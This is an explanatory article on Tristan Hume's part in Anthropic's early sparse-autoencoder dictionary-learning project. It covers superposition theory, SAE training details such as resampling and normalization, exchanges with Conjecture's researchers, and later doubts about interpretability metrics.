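# Tristan Hume and the engineering behind Anthropic's dictionary-learning research

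## Tristan Hume, Anthropic's interpretability team and sparse autoencoders

Tristan Hume is an engineer at Anthropic, where he now works on making its Claude language models run fast. He joined the company to do interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it works, and led an early version of its dictionary-learning project. Dictionary learning is a way of splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper that grew out of the project, credits Hume with leading that early version and names him as one of four people who built and maintained the project's basic framework, alongside Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken and Tom Henighan. Henighan took over the project from Hume.

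The motive for this research is partly safety. If people could read what a model is computing, they could look for dishonest reasoning or unsafe behaviour without having to trust the model's answers. Anthropic says its interpretability team increasingly applies such methods to real models.

### From trading systems to language models

Hume's background is in performance engineering. After a computer science degree at the University of Waterloo, he worked at the trading firm Jane Street from August 2019 to January 2022. He started at Anthropic on 7 February 2022, working on interpretability research and tools. On his site, he lists high-performance systems first among his interests and magic-trace first among his projects. He designed magic-trace at Jane Street and built it with an intern, Chris Lambert.

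Hume wrote an account of how Jane Street's tracing tool, Magic-trace, works. An ordinary profiler interrupts a program every 250 microseconds or so to record what it is doing. Jane Street's trading systems had to respond to network packets in far less time than that, so a profiler would usually miss the code that mattered. Magic-trace uses a feature of Intel processors that logs a program's path in hardware, using one bit for each conditional branch. It keeps roughly the last ten milliseconds before an event of interest and draws every function call on a timeline. The tool slowed the programs Hume measured by less than 10%, and it helped colleagues trace a slowdown of 100 nanoseconds to one change in the code.

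By December 2023, two months after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, Hume was leading Anthropic's performance optimization team, which then had about five specialists. In *All my favorite tracing tools* (2023), he explained that he chose this work because of comparative advantage, as he thought it was where his skills would most help the company's other teams, including alignment and interpretability researchers.

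He was still a lead on that team in January 2026, when he wrote Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. It describes a hiring test in which applicants speed up a program for a simulated accelerator, the kind of chip used to train and run language models. More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Hume has had to write three versions, because Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants within the time limit and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them. The test gives a fair idea of his work, fitting a computation to the hardware it runs on, though it has nothing to do with interpretability.

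### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes a token, each part of the network produces a list of numbers called its activation. In the layers relevant here, each number in the list comes from one neuron. The obvious way to study the network is to pick a neuron, collect the texts that make its number large, and see what they have in common.

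A single neuron in a neural network often responds to inputs that have nothing in common. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make it very hard to reason about a network one neuron at a time.

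Hume co-wrote two papers on this problem in 2022. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed a change to the arithmetic inside the network that encourages concepts to line up with neurons. The change increased the number of interpretable neurons, though Bricken and colleagues later concluded that it may have made other neurons even harder to interpret. Three months later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examined why polysemantic neurons arise.

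Elhage and colleagues list Hume as a core research contributor to the toy-models paper. According to their contribution statement, Chris Olah, who guided the research, suggested the toy model, and Nelson Elhage ran the basic experiments. Hume took part in the conversations behind the theory, drafted some sections and helped with the illustrations. His most distinctive credit is that he "brainstormed extensively about ways one might solve superposition" and pressed Olah on the subject. His recorded contribution was therefore mostly to thinking about how to solve superposition, which is what dictionary learning tries to do.

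### Superposition

The theory assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature. If several features are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. An activation of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the network would be limited to 512 features if they all had to be at right angles.

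Superposition is the hypothesis that networks get round this limit by representing each feature as its own combination of neurons, with directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive almost all the time, because two sparse features are seldom active together. Features in language seem to be very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people of modest fame, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

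To test the idea, they generated artificial data so that they would know its true features. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed a list x of these features into a shorter list h = Wx and was trained to rebuild x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment the network had 20 features to fit into 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the 5 most important and ignored the others. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in other arrangements. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more than 5 features, however rare they were.

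The ReLU matters because it stops some interference from causing errors. If one feature is active and another points away from it, the second feature gets a negative score, which the ReLU sets to zero.

For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The share of a dimension that feature i receives is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

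where W_i is the direction of feature i and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature has a product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of its two neighbours, so D = 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Three features at two-thirds of a dimension each fill the two dimensions exactly.

It is less clear how much of this geometry carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure about the neat shapes. Bricken and colleagues later found that features in a real but tiny language model cluster with related features instead of spreading out evenly.

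The toy-models paper proposed three responses. Researchers could build networks without superposition, find the features of an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. The first option was attractive, but Brian Chen, another member of the team, showed that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. For example, a network with a single neuron that is either on or off might face four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can give the correct token full probability in that case but must split its probability among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for both.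 That left dictionary learning, which finds the features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Anthropic's method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds activations through a wide middle layer. For an activation x of n numbers, an SAE with m features first computes how active each feature is:

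f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It then rebuilds the activation from those m numbers:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction of one feature, with length 1. The encoder matrix W_e gives every feature a score for the activation. The vector b_d shifts the activations to a common centre before encoding and shifts them back afterwards, while b_e raises or lowers the score at which each feature switches on. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many activations,

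‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the numbers in the vector, which only changes the effective strength of a given λ. The language model stays fixed while the SAE trains, and nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should learn. People inspect the features after training.

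A case small enough to do by hand has activations of two numbers and three features, A, B and C, arranged in the triangle described above. For simplicity, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, set both biases to zero, and take the activation x = (−1, 1.73). The score of a feature is the product of its direction with x:

| Feature | Direction | Score | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
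| A | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 |

So f = (0, 2, 0), and the reconstruction is twice the direction of B, which is (−1, 1.73) again. Neither number in the activation represents a single concept, because the first changes with all three features and the second with both B and C. The SAE still correctly identifies B as the only feature present.

The penalty makes (0, 2, 0) the best answer. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This means f = (1, 3, 1) also rebuilds x perfectly, and squared error alone can't separate the two answers. With λ = 0.1, however, the penalty is 0.5 for (1, 3, 1) and only 0.2 for (0, 2, 0). The penalty also makes feature activations slightly too low. Lowering B from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the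 penalty by 0.005, so the total loss falls.

Errors arise when features occur together. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE assigns both features half their true strength. Changing A's encoder row to (1, 0.58), at a right angle to B, would restore A to full strength, but A would then score zero whenever it appeared with C at equal strength. Training produces adjustments of this kind. Bricken and colleagues found that encoder directions tilt away from the matching decoder directions in ways that reduce confusion between similar features, which is why they let the two matrices differ.

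The team tried several more powerful ways of finding f, but there is no known efficient method for finding the sparsest answer exactly in general. An SAE instead uses one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues accepted this cruder method because it scales easily to very large datasets and because it is about as powerful as a layer of the language model, which makes it less likely to find features that the model itself could not use.

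### Why the method needs engineering

The triangle needs 12 weights, six in each matrix. An SAE with m features, trained on a layer of n neurons, needs about 2nm weights, and m has to be much larger than n if the layer holds many more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a very simple language model, with one layer of 512 neurons, and trained SAEs on it with up to 131,072 features. The largest had about 134 million weights. An SAE for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would need about 20 billion.

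The data also grows, because an SAE can learn a feature only from activations in which that feature appears. A concept that turns up once in a million tokens appears only about a thousand times in a billion. The team found that more data made features sharper and easier to interpret, and it settled on 8 billion activations for the 512-neuron layer. At two bytes per number, those would fill about 8 terabytes.

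Bricken and colleagues thought that for a large model the SAE might cost more to train than the model itself, partly because rare features could require running a substantial fraction of the model's training text through the model again. But they were encouraged that much of the remaining difficulty now looked like a problem of engineering and scale, because companies that train large language models already had people who were good at that.

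## The early dictionary-learning project under Hume

Little has been published about Hume's time leading the project. His team was probably training autoencoders by the end of 2022, and he co-wrote a progress note on the work in May 2023. The contribution statement of *Towards Monosemanticity* gives no date for his handover to Henighan.

According to Bricken and colleagues, Hume and at least six others, including Henighan, Templeton and Trenton Bricken, tried both classical dictionary-learning methods and SAEs on toy problems and on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They spent much of this effort looking for a numerical measure of whether dictionary learning had worked. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so the team wanted a measure it could trust at least in simple cases.

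Hume's most detailed public account of the project seems to be a comment on the forum LessWrong, replying to a group outside Anthropic that had just published much the same idea. His website describes dozens of his other projects but not this one.

### Conjecture's interim report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022 in response to Anthropic's work on superposition. They wanted to know whether an SAE finds the true features or just a set of directions that rebuilds the activations well.

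The researchers made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features. For each activation, they switched on an average of about 5 features, gave each a random strength between 0 and 1, and added them together. They made some features more common than others and introduced correlations between them, because they expected real features to behave like that.

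An SAE with 512 features recovered the true directions, which slightly surprised the researchers. The L1 penalty coefficient λ had to be between roughly 0.03 and 0.3 in their version of the loss. Below that range too many features were active at once, and above it too few. The number of features mattered less, since SAEs with up to eight times as many as necessary still recovered almost all the true ones.

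The results on a small language model were much less clear, and Sharkey later called them underwhelming. He strongly suspected his team had not trained those SAEs long enough. He also regretted suggesting that the model might hold more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, since many readers had taken the figure more seriously than he intended.

### What Hume's team was doing

A weekly digest of forum posts dates the report to 12 to 18 December 2022, so Hume's comment can't be earlier. It is unlikely to be later than April 2023, because Sharkey's reply treated better ways of initialising an SAE as still to be found, and *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge from that month, marked that task as done. Comments like this usually arrive within days of a post, so December 2022 is the most likely date.

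Hume wrote that his team had recently been working on very similar things. They were also training autoencoders by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. They were focusing more on making the method and its loss robust and extending it to real data.

Their synthetic data was simpler than Conjecture's, with equally common features that occurred independently of one another. This made the problem easier, because correlated features are hard to separate. Suppose two features point at right angles and always appear together at strength 1. An SAE can represent them separately, with feature activations that add up to 2, or it can use one feature that points halfway between them, with an activation of 1.41. Both options reconstruct the original activation perfectly, but the merged feature has a lower L1 penalty.

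Hume liked the more elaborate data, but by the time Sharkey replied, other commenters had questioned it and he had become less confident in it. Sharkey thought random directions might be less natural than those a network learns when it compresses features itself, as in the toy-models paper, though he didn't know whether this mattered for his experiments.

Hume's team had also tried dictionary learning on one-layer perceptrons, very simple networks, trained on MNIST. Nobody knew these networks' features in advance, but such a network works directly on the pixels of an image, so researchers can display a direction in its activation space as a pattern of pixels and judge by eye whether it looks like a meaningful part of a digit. MNIST was therefore a step between synthetic data, where the team knew the features, and language models, where the features were unknown and harder to see.

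Hume's last point in the comment was about the directions from which training starts. Conjecture used orthogonal initialisation, which sets the starting directions at right angles to each other as far as their number allows. Hume hadn't seen this before and asked whether Conjecture had compared it with anything else. His own team used something like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data varies most. Ordinary PCA gives at most one direction per dimension, so a dictionary with more directions than dimensions needs some extension of the method, which Hume did not describe.

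Sharkey asked for the details. He recalled, though he wasn't sure, that orthogonal initialisation had made learning faster, and he expected people to find something better. His suggestions included starting from the main axes of the weight matrix in the layer under study, with some noise added, or from noisy copies of the individual neurons' directions.

### Two ways to score a dictionary

When researchers know the true features, they still need a score for how well an SAE has found them. Conjecture used the cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true feature F_g, they took the most similar learned feature D_j, and then averaged over all G true features:

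MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (0.96, 0.28), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matches for the true features score 0.96 and 1, so the MMCS is 0.98. The extra direction, (0.6, 0.8), doesn't affect the score. MMCS can therefore compare dictionaries of different sizes, but it doesn't penalize an SAE for learning useless or duplicate features, a weakness that Conjecture acknowledged.

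Hume's team instead measured the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. For the true feature (1, 0) and the learned feature (0.96, 0.28), the difference is (0.04, −0.28), so the distance is about 0.28. If the learned vector doubles to (1.92, 0.56), the cosine similarity is still 0.96, but the distance rises to about 1.08.

Hume thought his team's measure had the advantage of allowing features of any length, while Conjecture's had a scale that people could understand immediately. For vectors of length 1, the choice makes little difference, because the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine) and both measures give the same best match. Sharkey replied that it was more intuitive to keep the scale in the feature activations than in the features. The SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* also does this.

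### The missing elbow

Neither score works on a real language model, where there are no known features to compare with. Researchers therefore need another way to decide how many features the SAE should have. An SAE with too few will miss features or merge them, while one with too many may split one true feature into several.

Hume reported that his team saw clear "loss elbows" on synthetic data but had not found any on real data. He was most likely describing a plot of loss against dictionary size. While the dictionary is too small, each extra feature captures something that was missing, and the loss falls quickly. Once every true feature has a direction, extra directions have little left to capture, so the curve bends at the true number of features and flattens out.

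A small calculation with two datasets shows what an elbow looks like and how it can fail to appear. In the first, the activations come from the three features of the earlier triangle, with one feature active at a time at strength 1. In the second, the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, so there are no separate features. The dictionary can use only one direction for each activation, and its directions are chosen to fit the data as well as possible.

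| Directions in the dictionary | Average squared error, triangle | Average squared error, circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.02 |

The error for the triangle falls steadily and stops falling at a size of three, while the error for the circle keeps shrinking, with no size standing out as the right one.

When a real network shows no elbow, its activations might be like the circle, or the researchers might not have tried a large enough dictionary. Someone who stopped at two directions would see no bend for the triangle either. The features might also differ greatly in how common they are. A direction for a very rare feature hardly changes the average loss, so the curve would flatten gradually even if there were a definite number of features. An elbow should be easiest to see when all features are equally common, as they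 were in Hume's synthetic data. He called the choice of dictionary size one of the important unsolved problems.

Conjecture had proposed three other ways to find the right size, none of which Hume's team had looked at:

- **Dead features.** On the toy data, features almost never died while the dictionary was no larger than the true number. They began to die when the dictionary or the L1 penalty became too large.
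- **Loss stickiness.** As the L1 penalty rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over some range and then jumped. The SAE recovered the true features well within the flat range.
- **Comparison with larger dictionaries.** Two dictionaries that have both found all the true features should agree with each other, while a dictionary that is too small will have merged features and agree less. Agreement with larger dictionaries should therefore peak at the right size.

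All three methods gave sensible answers on the toy data, but the language model behaved differently. No features died even in the largest dictionaries, and the average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4. Sharkey's team soon gave up on loss stickiness in its original form because, as they explained in *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, it made full recovery the hardest to tell from partial recovery.

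In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Bricken, Henighan and four colleagues, though not Hume, took a different approach and proposed measuring the information needed to write down both the dictionary and the feature activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down but may allow sparser activations, so the total could be lowest at the true number of features. They tested this on sparse synthetic data compressed into 32 dimensions. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the correct dictionary size.

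The measure proved unreliable on real activations. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE with hundreds of features active at once could have a lower total than a much sparser one, and the total did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead used a combination of measures, which included reading the features by hand. They also came to doubt that there is necessarily a correct number of features. A larger dictionary may show the same features at a finer resolution, in which case choosing a slightly wrong size does little harm.

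### Choosing sparse autoencoders

Classical dictionary learning usually alternates between two steps. It first holds the directions fixed and searches for the sparsest set of feature activations that fits each data point well. It then holds the activations fixed and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. Anthropic's synthetic experiments with the bounce used this kind of method. An SAE's encoder computes the activations in a single pass instead of searching for them.

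The team chose the SAE mainly because it scales easily. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, one pass through the encoder takes about 2 million multiplications per activation. A typical iterative search needs two such passes each time it improves its guess, so 100 improvements would take 200 times as much arithmetic. The extra arithmetic hardly matters for a toy problem, but it does for the 8 billion activations the team eventually used.

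The triangle also illustrates the team's other worry, that a more powerful method might find features the model itself can't use. When A and B are both present, a classical search would find nearly the full strength of each, while the simple encoder finds only half. But the next layer of a language model can't run such a search, so what it can recover from the activation may be closer to the encoder's estimate. Bricken and colleagues also mention significant problems with overfitting in the standard methods.

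The decision to use SAEs was less obvious at the time than it looks now. In May 2023 Anthropic still described them as more fragile than classical methods and more sensitive to their training settings, and Henighan and Olah wanted something that combined the strengths of both. Bricken first implemented SAEs within the project and argued for them. He and his co-authors also credit Sharkey's group with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. The method did eventually scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

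The May 2023 note that Hume co-wrote was much more cautious. Experiments on real models had produced interesting but inconclusive results, and the team could not tell whether the features it found were fundamental to the models or only a convenient way of looking at them. It had concluded that small, ad hoc experiments would not settle the question, so it was building the infrastructure for a large, systematic study. The team hoped to either find superposition in real models or gain good reason to doubt the approach.

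## The framework and data pipeline behind Towards Monosemanticity, 2023

By October 2023 the team, now under Henighan, had finished the large study it had been preparing for in May. *Towards Monosemanticity* doesn't say how Templeton, Bricken, Henighan and Hume divided the work on the basic framework, so it isn't clear which parts were Hume's.

The other engineering credits are more specific, and all go to other people. Templeton, working with Bricken and Tom Conerly, scaled the experiments up to large numbers of tokens. Robert Lasenby wrote tools for training extremely small language models, and Yifan Wu imported the Pile, a public collection of text. Bricken and Templeton searched at length for better algorithms and settings. They also built the tools that collect data for the visualizations, and Conerly greatly sped up that work. Brian Chen, with support from Shan Carter, created the interface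 for browsing features, which replaced a much earlier version by Bricken.

### Ten billion activations

The study used a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, far more than such a small model would normally get, because they thought long training might produce cleaner features. They chose the Pile over Anthropic's own data so that others could reproduce the results more easily.

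To make a dataset for the SAEs, the team ran the finished model on 40 million separate passages of text, called contexts, and took the activations at 250 tokens from each. This produced 10 billion activations of 512 numbers each. Bricken and colleagues don't give the precision they used, but the dataset would take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number, or 20 at four.

In 2023 the SAEs were small compared with the data. Training usually requires storing about four numbers per weight, so the largest SAE, with 134 million weights, needed only about 2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. That fits easily on one accelerator. Strad's *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, which summarizes a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, also reports that the SAEs for earlier, smaller models could run on a single card.

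The team shuffled all the activations together before training. Each SAE update uses a batch of 8,192 activations. Without shuffling, a batch would cover only about 33 contexts, and tokens from the same context tend to share a topic, a language and a format. If those contexts were all English news stories, the SAE would learn almost nothing about Hebrew or computer code from that batch. A batch of similar examples also acts like a smaller batch, though it takes just as much compute to process. After a complete shuffle, a batch contains on average fewer than one pair of activations from the same context.

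The team also used each activation at most once. A million updates took just over 8 billion activations and left nearly 2 billion unused. Bricken and colleagues found that avoiding repetition was important for the best results, although they don't explain why in detail. One likely reason is that repeated data contains fewer distinct examples of rare features. Going through one billion activations eight times would take as many updates, but a feature active on one token in a million would have only about 1,000 distinct examples instead of 8,000.

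Repetition can also encourage memorization. In earlier work with the toy model of superposition, Henighan and colleagues found that many passes over a small dataset led the network to store individual examples instead of general features. The SAE dataset was much larger, so how much memorization mattered here is unclear.

### Reviving dead features

Some sparse autoencoder features stop activating during training. Once a feature's score is below zero for every activation in the data, the ReLU always outputs zero, and a small change to the feature's encoder weights doesn't affect the loss. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so the feature usually stays inactive.

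Bricken and colleagues found that features died more often when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small or training went on for too long. Repeated data and too many tokens per context had the same effect. Bricken and Templeton introduced a procedure called resampling to give dead features a second chance:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 updates, find every feature that has not been active during the previous 12,500 updates.
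2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 activations.
3. Give each of these activations a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead feature, draw one activation using those chances, scale it to length 1 and make it the feature's new decoder direction.
5. Point the feature's encoder weights in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its encoder bias to zero.
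6. Reset the values that the training algorithm has stored for every weight and bias that changed.

The waiting period in step 1 covers about 102 million activations. A feature that activates on one token in a million should do so about 100 times in that period, so that level of rarity is very unlikely to explain a feature that never activates.

Squaring the loss in step 3 makes selection more likely for the activations that the SAE reconstructs worst. If three activations have losses of 1, 2 and 3, their chances of selection are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. The new feature therefore tends to start by representing something the dictionary lacks. The small encoder weights in step 5 make it fire only weakly at first, so it disturbs the rest of the SAE less.

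Resampling worked better than leaving dead features alone or giving them ordinary random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. In A/1, the 4,096-feature SAE that the team studied most closely, 168 features were dead by the end. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other odd properties. The team excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, from its later analyses.

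These very rare features were a bigger problem than the dead ones. When the team plotted how often each feature was active, the plot often had two peaks, and almost none of the features in the rarer group made sense to a reader. Bricken and colleagues concluded that this group was probably an artifact of SAE training. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reproduced the main results with his own model and code. He found no dead features, but more than half of the features were in a rarely active group, and nearly all of those had almost the same encoder direction.

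The problem got worse as dictionaries grew. Templeton, Joshua Batson and Henighan wrote in a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, that such features took up most of the capacity of very wide SAEs. A team could train a much larger dictionary and get few additional useful features.

### Keeping directions at length 1

Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could double a direction's length and halve the corresponding feature activation, which would halve the L1 penalty on that feature without changing the reconstruction or improving the SAE.

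Their first version rescaled the decoder directions to length 1 after each update. This caused a problem with Adam, the algorithm they used for training. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to calculate the next update. Part of the gradient for a decoder direction usually points along the direction itself and would only change its length. Rescaling cancelled that part of the update, but Adam's averages still included it, so it affected later updates.

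The team solved this by removing that part of the gradient before passing it to Adam. For a direction d and a gradient g, the corrected gradient is

g′ = g − (g · d)d

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), then g · d = 0.6 and the corrected gradient is g′ = (0.64, −0.48). This is at a right angle to d, so it turns the direction without stretching it. Bricken and colleagues report that the correction produces a small but real reduction in the total loss.

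The team added b_d, the learned centre of the activations, to both the encoder and the decoder because of its early experiments on toy problems. When the toy data had a bias, SAEs didn't show the "bounce" at the correct dictionary size until b_d was in both places. The team initialised b_d to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

It's hard to know how much each of these choices contributed. The team adopted them at different times and knew they could interact, so it did not rigorously test each one separately. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Conerly and four colleagues reported that they had dropped the fixed length for feature directions. They instead multiplied each feature activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, so that lengthening a direction no longer reduced the penalty. They considered this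 their most important change since the 2023 paper. They had also stopped resampling, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training.

### The feature pages

After an SAE is trained, someone still has to work out what each feature means. The team made a page for every feature in 90 dictionaries, showing where the feature is active and how it affects the model's predictions.

The examples on these pages come from a subset of 100 million tokens. The team took only 10 tokens from each of about 10 million different contexts. Each example shows the chosen token with four tokens on either side. For A/1 alone, the subset has about 400 billion feature activations, nearly all of them zero.

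The pages include examples from across a feature's activation range. For its own scoring, the team divided the range between zero and the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Looking only at the strongest examples can be misleading, because many polysemantic neurons seem to represent one concept at the top of their range and several lower down.

One feature in A/1 responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would overestimate how specific the feature is, but the weak activations matter less because they have less effect on the model's output.

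Because the model has only one layer, the features are followed only by matrix multiplications and a normalization step. The team replaced the normalization step with a linear approximation. Multiplying a feature's direction by the resulting matrices then gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, which estimates how much the feature raises or lowers that token's score as the next token. For the Arabic feature, the highest numbers are mostly for Arabic characters and tokens that represent parts of them.

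The pages also show the effect of removing a feature. Templeton's tools ran the model up to the relevant layer, subtracted the feature's contribution at every token in the context and then completed the run. If a token became less likely, the feature had been helping to predict it. An orange background marks the tokens where the feature is active, blue underlining marks predictions it helped and red underlining marks those it hurt.

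This is better evidence than the examples alone. The SAE learns only from activations, with no information about how the model uses them afterwards. If removing the Arabic feature makes Arabic text harder to predict, the feature is probably something the model was using, not just a pattern in the training text.

### No reliable measure of quality

All this inspection was slow, and the team needed to compare many SAEs. It therefore relied on several rough measures, including the reconstruction error, the average number of active features and the plots of how often features were active. It also measured how well the language model worked when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations:

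loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when the layer's activations are set to zero. A/1 recovered 79%, and an SAE with 131,072 features and a weak L1 penalty recovered 94.5%.

These figures probably make the SAEs look better than they were. Setting a whole layer to zero greatly increases the model's loss, so even a poor substitute for the layer can undo much of that increase. Bricken and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch with a much smaller layer could reach similarly high percentages. The figures also don't show whether the features make sense.

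An SAE can reconstruct its data well and still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four recent types of SAE, each of which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. This was a much harder test than Conjecture's toy data, which had only twice as many features as dimensions.

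Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any of their numerical measures. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. However, one person can't score every feature in 90 dictionaries this way.

The team therefore automated part of the job. It gave Claude 49 examples for a feature and asked for an explanation. In a separate conversation, Claude used only that explanation to predict the feature's activations on about 60 new examples. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Features also scored much higher than neurons on this test.

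A control experiment showed that automated interpretability scores could be misleading. Templeton randomly shuffled the numbers within each of the trained language model's weight matrices, which kept the same values but destroyed whatever the model had learned. The team then trained an SAE on the randomized model's activations, and the resulting features had a higher median score than those from the real model.

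Bricken and colleagues explained this by separating the features into two groups. Many features of the randomized model responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. Even a model with random weights receives the same input each time a token appears, so its activations contain information about which token it was. Claude could easily explain such a feature and predict its activations almost perfectly. The real model's remaining features scored higher than the randomized model's, which did about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

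Other tests did favour the real model. In one, Claude used its explanations to judge which tokens a feature made more likely, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its median accuracy was 74% for the real model's features and 50% for the randomized model's. Human scorers also rated the real model's features higher, partly because they considered these effects on the output. The control therefore casts more doubt on the automated activation score than on the features.

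In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that the problem extends to much larger models. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE. To score an explanation, they marked certain tokens in a text and asked the language model whether the marks matched the feature.

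The trained and randomized models often got similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. As another control, the researchers replaced the input for each token with fresh random noise every time it appeared, and the score fell to roughly chance. This suggests that the score depends heavily on each token having a consistent input, which doesn't require any training. Heap and colleagues say that the 2023 automated interpretability scores did separate random from trained models. That is true of the test on output tokens, but on activations the randomized model had the higher median.

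They suggest that the text itself may already contain sparse features, which random weights mostly preserve. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of the same few features with new directions. An SAE could then find interpretable features even in a model that had learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, but not the randomized ones, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract concepts. The researchers conclude only that a high average score is poor evidence of success, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

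More recent work has found similar weaknesses in other tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding either the encoder weights or the decoder directions at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at making targeted changes to a model's behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and found that some of its scores got worse as training went on.

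## Scaling the pipeline to Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024, and later work

Bricken and colleagues forecast that a larger model's SAE would have 20 billion weights, split between two matrices of 10 billion, each linking 10,000 neurons to 1 million features. Anthropic recruited engineers for work on that scale. In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, a job advertisement from the months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, it called superposition "primarily an engineering challenge".

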